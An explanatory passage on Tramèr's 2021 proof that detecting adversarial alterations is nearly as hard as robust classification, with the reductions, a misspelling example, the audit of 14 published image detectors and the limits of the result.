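Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, a model that detects alterations up to a given size can be turned into one that answers correctly under alterations up to half that size. This limits how much easier detection can be, even though a detector can reject a text without working out what it originally said.

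The proof concerns a classifier that can also reject an input. The classifier is robust on a text, up to distance ε, if it classifies the clean text correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance. Rejecting the clean text counts as an error, so a classifier that rejects everything is not robust.

Suppose such a system is robust to any two character edits. It can then form the basis of a classifier that never rejects and is robust to any one edit:

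1. The new classifier runs the system on the text it receives. If the system gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the system rejects the text, the classifier searches all the strings within one edit of it for one that the system accepts, and uses the label of that string.

The search must succeed, because the clean text is one edit away and the system accepts it. Any other string the search finds is at most two edits from the clean text, one for the attacker's change and one for the search. Since the system is robust to two edits, any string it accepts within that distance must have the correct label. In general, robust detection at distance ε gives robust classification at ε/2.

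Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can become a detector at ε by rejecting any input that has a neighbour within ε/2 with a different label. Suppose this detector accepted an altered text at distance ε from the clean text and gave it a wrong label. Every neighbour of the altered text within ε/2 would then have the same wrong label, including one halfway to the clean text. But the classifier is robust at ε/2, so it must label that halfway text correctly. The detector's accuracy on clean text is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean texts that have a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2.

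For misspellings, the first construction resembles a spelling corrector. A system that rejects every text containing a non-word would catch "beuatiful", and the construction would then search for a nearby text made of real words. Both the system and the search fail if one edit turns "not" into "now", since both are real words. The system would also reject texts with accidental typos, and Tramèr's definition counts those rejections as errors.

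Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors for altered images. In 12 cases, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one detector's reported 75% robust accuracy on small photographs at a distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later work broke several of them.

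The same check could apply to a language model trained with both losses. If its detector appears robust to four edits, the developer can compare its score with the best classifiers' scores against two edits. If the detector scores much higher, that would be a reason to suspect that the test was too weak.

The proof ignores the computing time needed for the search, which is impractical for images, so detection could still take much less computation than classification. Tramèr argues that the implausible claims remain implausible, because nobody knows how to achieve such robustness even with unlimited computing time, and a shortage of training data appears to be the main obstacle. The search time also depends on which alterations are allowed. A text of 100 lower-case letters and spaces has about 5,300 versions within one edit, which a program could check, but more than 10^16 within five.

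The proof also requires a distance measure in which going from one text to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The number of character edits meets this condition. Human judgments of similarity in meaning may not meet it, because a series of replacements that each seem harmless can produce a sentence with a different meaning. Tramèr checked only image detectors, so the result does not show how many published text detectors make implausible claims.
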